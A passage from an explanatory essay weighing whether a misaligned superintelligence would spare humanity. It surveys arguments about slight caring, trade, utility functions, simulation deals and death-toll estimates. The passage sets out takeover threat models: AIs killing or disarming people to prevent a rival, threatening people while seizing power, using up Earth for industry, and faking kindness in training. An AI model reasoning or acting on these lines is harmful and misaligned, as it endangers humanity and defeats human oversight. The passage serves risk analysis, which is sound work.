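Greenblatt gives three reasons why a small motive to spare Earth might fail. Two are impatience and a race between AIs, and the third is that the AI might never get round to acting on the motive. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their other work, because even a small task takes somebody's attention. Most people would like wild chimpanzees to survive, for example, but the chimpanzees' forests keep shrinking, partly because the people who clear the land are not the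 ones who care most. Greenblatt thinks an AI in charge of a huge industrial expansion might manage small priorities better than people do.

A reader of the notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If Greenblatt's other figure is right, the chance that an AI has a small motive to spare Earth, and that this motive is enough, would be about 10 per cent instead of 70. Both estimates are personal judgements, and the gap between them shows how little anyone knows about what an AI would want.

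### Cheap things still need a reason

Hardly anyone keeps a pile of forty-one stones in the house, even though it would cost almost nothing. If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses this example to show that a low cost is not a reason to do something. Likewise, few people put out sugar for the nearest anthill, though they could easily afford to.

The stones example is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would spare Earth just because doing so would take few resources, but a weaker answer to Christiano, who gives reasons why an AI might care about people in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of his case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They expect at least one reader to bring forty-one stones indoors just to prove a point, since people can care slightly about almost any idea they encounter.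 But they suspect that this is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past, and do not expect AIs to share it.

Another difference is that people are already here, whereas somebody would have to fetch the stones. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight proposed a different comparison with the billionaire Bernard Arnault. In it, Arnault seizes a company that earned its founder $77 a year and builds it up to earn $170 billion, and the founder then asks for $77 a year as a pension. Arnault would probably agree. This comparison is fairer to people's situation, but it works because Arnault would presumably feel that he owed the founder something. The dispute is over whether an AI would feel anything similar.

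### Is slight caring almost as hard as alignment?

Soares argues that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", which is the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. He thinks the hard part is getting the AI to care about people themselves, rather than some stand-in for them, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its own goals. Developers who could make an AI care a little in this way could presumably make it care a lot, so aiming for only a little doesn't make the task much easier.

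Christiano replies that people evolved to be somewhat kind without any deliberate effort to make them so. This is a good reply to one reading of Soares's claim, because a trait that developers cannot reliably produce could still appear by accident. For Soares to be right about the outcome, as well as about the difficulty of making an AI care, accidental caring must also be rare.

He and Yudkowsky think it is. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares points out that people are good at telling when someone who wants to make a deal with them doesn't really care about them, and that such people do worse as a result. Caring therefore benefits the humans who do it, because others can check that it is genuine. Yudkowsky lists about ten other circumstances that helped make humans caring, such as our habit of understanding others through empathy, and doubts that training an AI would reproduce them.

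Christiano thinks the length of this list counts against them. If ten separate influences each made people somewhat kinder, kindness doesn't depend on a rare combination, and other minds might become kind through different influences. AIs learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and are rewarded in training for treating people well. But developers can't yet check whether an AI's kindness is genuine, as people often can with one another, so training may reward convincing pretense just as much.

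Christiano finds one argument against expecting an AI to be kind more persuasive. Human feelings evolved before people were clever enough to calculate when kindness would benefit them, and there was too little time afterwards for evolution to remove those feelings. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes cleverer, so training could remove kindness that serves no purpose. He adds that this would happen only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage in training.

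### Would the AI prefer a substitute?

The two sides disagree less than it first appears about whether an AI would care slightly about humans. In his reply to Christiano, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expects such an AI to build an optimised imitation of humanity, which he doesn't count as survival.

Suppose training leaves an AI wanting satisfied users. Real people are often tired, bored or annoyed, while a program that imitated a delighted user could run all day on very little power. The AI would do better to replace people with billions of copies of that program. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about art. An AI that loved art would not need to keep human artists if it could get more of what it liked in another way. The same source's *Won't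 AI find us fascinating or historically important?* suggests that an AI that valued its own history might just store people's brains, or a record of how their atoms had been arranged.

An AI that cared about people could also harm them, because its other wants would affect that concern. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the way many people who want to preserve nature would still like to get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to alter people. One that wanted to give people whatever they asked for might kill everyone the first time somebody wished for the end of the world.

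Soares illustrates the problem with an example about fish. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship, because he would like that better. He takes this as evidence that people don't really have the kind of concern Christiano describes, since they would pass up even a cheap act if a slightly different one appealed to them more.

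Christiano answers that ordinary people trying to help a creature would stop and try something else if it considered their help as bad as murder. They could tell that it objected to dying even if they had no complete theory of what it wanted. He is probably right about most people, at least when the creature can speak for itself, which the wolves that people bred into pugs could not.

This exchange made Soares slightly more inclined to think that an AI might keep existing people and alter them to its taste instead of killing them. That would save them from having Earth used up around them, but what the AI did to them might be no better.

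### Trade with aliens and with agents elsewhere

Even an indifferent AI might spare people if someone else would reward it. It could one day meet aliens who cared about the survival of other species and would trade for living humans, or for stored records of their brains. The reward could also come from agents it had never met. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes that if humanity succeeds in building an AI that shares its values, it should later run many simulations of worlds where an AI has just taken over. An AI that spared its simulated Earth would receive ten real planets, and one that didn't would get at most a computer to run on. An AI that had just taken over our world could not tell whether it was in such a simulation. If it would lose one planet by sparing a real Earth and gain ten by sparing a simulated one, sparing Earth would be the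 better bet whenever the chance of being in a simulation was above one in eleven.

Soares accepts that an AI might sell stored brains to aliens, but says most people would call that death. He objects to the plan with simulations because successful humans might be too rare to offer enough in return. In one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits into branches where chance events turn out differently. If success required 75 fifty-fifty events to go humanity's way, it would happen in only one branch in 4 × 10²². Even if the humans in that branch gave away all 10²¹ stars they could reach, each losing branch would get about a fortieth of a star. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad, and argues that they should be calculated from perhaps 200 years ago, when the outcome was less settled.

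The plan also requires the AI to commit to sparing people before it is smart enough to tell whether its world is real, and to value planets outside the world it knows. When a reader asked Greenblatt how much of his optimism that an AI would care slightly about people came from trade, he guessed 60 per cent, and 40 per cent from the AI's own values. A good part of his 85 per cent therefore depends on trade, which is the more speculative route.

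### Does a little caring mean a small share?

An AI that gave people a thousandth of its concern would not necessarily give them a thousandth of its resources, or even a trillionth. The commenter who had objected to Greenblatt that even a billionth of the reachable universe is a whole galaxy gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. If both cost the same, that person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit money on apples. An AI that measures everything on one scale could likewise prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but always find a better use for the resources that would keep them alive.

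Two AIs with different utility functions (formulas for how good an AI considers an outcome) illustrate when this happens. Let *G* be the number of galaxies an AI can use for its other goals. Both AIs add 0.001 to their score if people survive.

- The linear AI's score is *G*, so every galaxy is worth as much as the first.
- The logarithmic AI's score is ln *G*, so each galaxy is worth less than the one before. Its billionth galaxy adds only a billionth of a point.

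| | Linear AI | Logarithmic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Most it would give up for people if it had one galaxy | 0.001 of a galaxy | 0.001 of a galaxy |
| Most it would give up if it had 20 billion galaxies | 0.001 of a galaxy | 20 million galaxies |
| What it does if sparing Earth would lose it a quarter of a galaxy | Uses up Earth | Spares Earth |

If each AI had one galaxy, both would give up a thousandth of it for people, so they would seem to care about people equally. If each had the whole reachable universe, the logarithmic AI would give up a thousandth of it, while the linear AI would still give up only a thousandth of a galaxy. That is tens of millions of stars, which seems like more than a slight concern, but the linear AI would have to care 250 times as much to accept a month's delay.

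A larger universe makes the linear AI less willing to spare Earth, although it makes the logarithmic AI more willing. A month's delay means losing the same share of the reachable galaxies however many there are, so the linear AI loses more galaxies when more are within reach. If only 20 million were within reach, it would lose about 0.0003 of a galaxy and would spare Earth.

Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns, because his definition of slight caring already includes a willingness to accept a loss this small. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive. But people often have other kinds of motives. He said that even a fairly strict utilitarian would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

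A person like that is following something closer to a rule against killing than a judgment of how much each life is worth. An AI with such a rule might spare Earth even if it valued every galaxy equally. The commenter thought that this suited people, who often seem to compromise between competing motives, but fit AIs trained by reinforcement learning poorly, since they learn by being rewarded for good results. Neither of them offered measurements, and the human evidence is limited because nobody has ever had the chance to gain a galaxy.

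Greenblatt's definition makes his argument consistent, but it also makes his 85 per cent a bolder estimate than it sounds, because a slight liking for people would not be enough to make the AI spare them. Unless others reward it for doing so, its concern must grow with its wealth or work like a rule that a large gain cannot easily override.

### Could people buy their safety?

People might not need the AI to care about them if they had something to sell it. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

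| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To have 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both products faster, but its advantage is greater for buns. It therefore makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, which saves Freedonia an hour and Sylvania five.

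The law compares trading with not trading. It assumes each country keeps its land and workers, so it doesn't show that trading is better than conquest. Suppose Freedonia could take Sylvania's land without losing anything and build automatic bakeries there that saved it two hours. Trade saves it only one hour, so it would do better to take the land. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of America, where the settlers could gain more from taking the land than from trading with the people who lived on it.

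The law also doesn't guarantee that anyone can earn enough to live on. A horse can still pull a cart after its owner buys a lorry, but its work may be worth less than the cost of its hay. Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that many of those left are alive because some people enjoy having them around.

The world has about 6,000 square metres of farmland and pasture per person. Solar panels covering that area, at an average of 40 watts per square metre, would supply about 240 kilowatts, enough to run roughly a hundred of today's most powerful AI chips. To keep the land by trade alone, each person would have to produce more for the AI than those chips could. That seems very unlikely, since a superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly every intellectual task.

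Some of Yudkowsky's critics reply that people would fight back if an AI took the land, but that matters only while they can still do serious damage. Other commenters suggest that even an AI that people cannot stop might treat them well to protect its reputation, since aliens or other AIs might be reluctant to deal with an AI that had destroyed its makers. It might also keep people for scientific study, but it could probably do that with a few thousand of them in a shelter.

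People would have much more to offer early on, while the AI still needed their factories and cooperation. In return, they could ask it to promise to leave Earth habitable. But they would have to help first, and the AI would have to keep its promise after it no longer needed them. It would do so only if it cared about keeping promises or expected someone else to punish it for breaking this one.

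## What other reasons could an AI have to act against people on Earth?

Even if the cheapest-atoms argument failed, an AI could still be dangerous to people on Earth. It might worry that they would build a second superintelligence to compete with it. If it was too weak to be sure of winning, it might harm many people while taking power. It might also want something from people, or from Earth in particular, that it couldn't get from asteroids.

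### Preventing a rival

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence may be able to build another, which could threaten the first even if people alone might not. He adds in a footnote that killing people sounds much easier than building a monitoring system that would catch every attempt to make a competitor, even by people trying to evade it. *Book Review*, a review of his and Yudkowsky's book, mentions that people might also set off nuclear weapons.

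Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about advanced AI for many years, replied to Soares's post that a powerful AI could simply guard people. He thinks several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with a human body, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The guards could also look after people's homes and equipment.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of what the whole body uses, so Shulman's estimate assumes that an AI can run a mind about as efficiently as a brain does. Today's chips are much less efficient. Running ten of the most powerful ones for each person would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ watts, ten times the power people use now. Guarding people this way would take only half a trillionth of the power of an AI with a complete Dyson swarm. An AI whose industry had doubled only three times from today's level could not supply that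 much power, so it would first need more efficient chips.

Paul Christiano gives a similar estimate in the same discussion. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on guarding against people and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of them seriously inconveniencing it. The remaining risk could matter more to the AI than the resources spent on guards. If the AI would lose a tenth of everything it had in a serious inconvenience, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be an expected loss of one part in ten billion, which is six times what the AI would lose from a month's delay. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people would accept the risk, but an indifferent AI would not if killing them was safer.

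A participant in a related discussion argued, without giving numbers, that even a small threat from people would be reason enough to kill them if it exceeded what the AI would lose by doing so. He also doubted that guards could stop people from building a rival AI for as long as people survived, because somebody might eventually work out how to do it unnoticed. But the first AI would have grown by then. If it had a Dyson swarm, a rival that took over all the energy people use today would start with less than a ten-trillionth of its power.

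For this reason, a commenter on Soares's post thought that this motive applied mainly to the transition period, before the first AI was clearly dominant. After that, the AI would have more to fear from successors it built, because it would be much better at building them than people were. Another commenter replied that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. That is true, but people would become less and less of a problem as the AI grew.

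The AI could also stop people from building a rival without killing anyone directly. A commenter in the discussion suggests that it could destroy human technology, since billions of people without machines could not build a superintelligence. As the commenter admits, most people depend on global supply chains to stay alive, so this might be almost as deadly as killing them directly. Closing only the factories that make advanced chips would do much less harm, and might be enough if the AI could stop people from rebuilding them.

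### Taking and keeping power

An AI that is not yet sure of winning might harm people for reasons unrelated to their atoms. In his comment, Christiano suggests that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. It might also find it hard to be sure that living people were harmless. In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs that take over are less powerful. He adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. If many AIs were acting separately, he says, it would be more likely that one of them would benefit from a disaster.

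An AI also has reasons for restraint, since it may need human allies for a while and attacking people early could provoke a response that stops it. Greenblatt points to AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AIs gradually gain control. He thinks killing people early in that scenario would have made the AIs' success less certain, and that killing them at the end made almost no difference to the AIs' chances.

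Greenblatt also found a comparison with coups moderately persuasive, since coups usually kill a small share of a country's population. Commenters on the forum version of the Redwood Research notes objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI may not. Greenblatt answered that leaders of countries whose wealth comes mostly from minerals need very few of their citizens. Another commenter replied that such leaders still have to sell the minerals abroad and would face sanctions if they committed mass murder. The comparison therefore applies better to an AI that still needs human workers and trade than to one whose robots can replace them.

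One commenter found a tension in Greenblatt's position. An AI can safely spare everyone only if it is far ahead of people, and Greenblatt doubts that an AI will pull far ahead very suddenly. But an AI that people trusted could build a large lead over several years. Whether it would then need to kill people depends partly on how soon they noticed what it was doing.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that even an AI with the wrong goals would be quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate people. Based on evolutionary biology and game theory, it predicts that the AI would cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, as agents that are powerful relative to one another tend to do. This is reasonable while people and the AI can still seriously hurt each other. Once people can no longer seriously hurt the AI, it has much less reason to cooperate with them. Even if the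 AI ignored people, they wouldn't be safe if it used up what they live on.

### Preferences about people or Earth

An AI might want things that more resources could not give it. The examples in Christiano's comment include an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre and one that just doesn't like people very much.

People feature so heavily in an AI's training that it could end up with strange wishes about them. Greenblatt considers it possible but unlikely that an AI would actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounted to killing them. He thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. He also says an AI might threaten people to get something from another agent that cared about them, which he thinks could lead to outcomes worse than death.

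The AI would give up very little by sparing Earth, so small preferences matter, including harmful ones. Christiano accepts that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources an AI could gain by killing people. If an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to keep Earth as it is, but two billionths to turn it into something else, it would change the planet.

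A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI might want to make Earth beautiful, save its ecosystem or maximise obedience to the law, and might do so in ways that killed everyone. He asked why an AI that acted on small motives would act only on the kind ones. Greenblatt answered that he had allowed for such wishes, and that an AI with unusual plans for the planet could still keep people alive in shelters. Shelters wouldn't help if the AI wanted to change the people themselves.

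### Which causes are most likely?

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. In his comment, he says a completely indifferent AI might kill people incidentally for resources, but he considers each of three other causes more likely. He ranks conflict between powerful AIs as the most likely. The other two are weak AIs that kill people during a takeover and AIs that want something other than as many resources as possible, and he doesn't rank these against each other. He gives no probability for any of the four.

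His ranking makes indifference seem less important, but it doesn't necessarily do the same for the use of Earth's resources. AIs at war might take resources from people, and he includes impatient AIs in the last group. In both cases, people could still die from industrial growth.

Greenblatt estimates the death toll if misaligned AIs, which act seriously against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent and expected deaths at about 50 per cent. Expected deaths are the average share of people killed across all possible outcomes, so 50 per cent could mean that half of humanity is certain to die or that there is an even chance that everyone dies.

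| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill or drastically alter people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| All causes together | About 50% of people die on average | About 25% |

Greenblatt counts drastic changes to someone without their informed consent as death. Extinction means that everyone dies because of the takeover within 300 years. The 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of people includes the chance that it causes extinction.

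His estimate of deaths from industrial expansion starts with a roughly 70 per cent chance that the AIs have a small motive to keep people alive and that it is enough. He raises the odds of survival slightly for two reasons. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AIs would care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, and some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He puts expected deaths at about 30 per cent of people, because expansion could also kill a smaller share in other cases.

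Greenblatt's figures allow a rough estimate of the danger that would remain if AIs never harmed people through industrial expansion. If the causes are independent and the active wish to harm people accounts for about 7 per cent of expected deaths, removing expansion lowers expected deaths from about 50 to 30 per cent. The chance of extinction falls proportionally more, from about 25 to 9 per cent. On these figures, industrial expansion accounts for most of the risk of extinction but less than half of the expected deaths.

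The calculation removes more than the cheapest-atoms argument covers. Greenblatt's figure for expansion also includes AIs that care slightly about people but use up Earth because they are impatient or racing one another.

His estimates have also changed. In an early comment on Soares's post, he said that if AIs took over, there was a one-in-three chance they would kill literally everyone. He later thought this was too high, and put the chance that more than 99 per cent of people would die at perhaps 20 per cent. In the discussion of his 2025 notes, he became less optimistic again, raising the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35 per cent and putting the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 per cent.

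### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, who wrote a response to Greenblatt's notes, puts expected deaths from an AI takeover much higher, at about 89 per cent. He thinks superintelligence will probably kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone, mainly because people would fight back if they saw that industry was about to make Earth unlivable. Either they would defeat the AI, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. An AI that killed billions but spared the rest would have to care enough about people to avoid exterminating them, but not enough to avoid the earlier deaths.

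He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. He also expects human defences to limit deaths until the defences fail, after which many more people would die. But disasters that affect whole populations often kill many people without killing everyone. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of the people in Europe. Levin's argument about resistance is stronger than the comparison with accidents, because an AI, unlike a disease, could deliberately keep going until nobody threatened it. The argument is weaker for an AI that took control so completely that nobody could resist.

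Levin also objects to treating a rogue AI as perfectly rational. He says that when today's AIs defy people, they are usually hallucinating or acting out a malicious character. A superintelligence with similar faults might kill everyone even if this harmed its own interests. If he is right, calculations of how little it would lose by sparing Earth are a poor guide to what it would do.

His 89 per cent is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 50, because the two estimates seem to count different outcomes as takeovers. Levin's full forecast for superintelligence has three parts:

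- a 29 per cent chance of extinction, or of a tiny fraction of humanity surviving in zoo-like conditions
- an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die
- a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent die.

The 89 per cent follows if only the first two groups count as takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89. Greenblatt's definition would also include an AI that seized all power and killed hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of Levin's remaining 63 percentage points, the expected share of humanity killed in a takeover would fall to about 70 per cent. That is still well above Greenblatt's figure, so the difference in definitions explains only part of the disagreement.

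All these numbers are Greenblatt's and Levin's personal judgements, not estimates derived from data about takeovers. Greenblatt's breakdown is more useful for judging the cheapest-atoms argument because, unlike Levin's, it separates industrial expansion from the other causes.

### What going to space would change

Moving to space might at first give an AI more reason to worry that people would build a rival superintelligence. Even if the AI could immediately set up the finished lunar industry described in the study by Metzger and his colleagues, that industry would take about 12 years to match the energy people use today. Until then, people would have more power for building a second superintelligence than the first one had in space. An AI that left would therefore want to control what people built, or at least watch them. Later, as it grew in space, both a rival and the effort of guarding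 against one would matter less to it.

Industry in space would come too late to prevent deaths during a takeover, because an AI would probably need control of rockets and factories on Earth to build it. The prospect of space could still help before a takeover if people and the AI agreed that the AI could expand there peacefully. People would have to trust the AI with the rockets and factories, and the AI would have to trust people not to build a rival AI while it was still weak.

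An AI might have preferences about Earth or its people that resources in space could not satisfy. If it wanted this particular planet as a data centre, it would not accept Mercury instead, and if it disliked people, it could act against them even from orbit. Resources in space would make people safer only if the AI would accept something similar elsewhere and was willing to wait for it.
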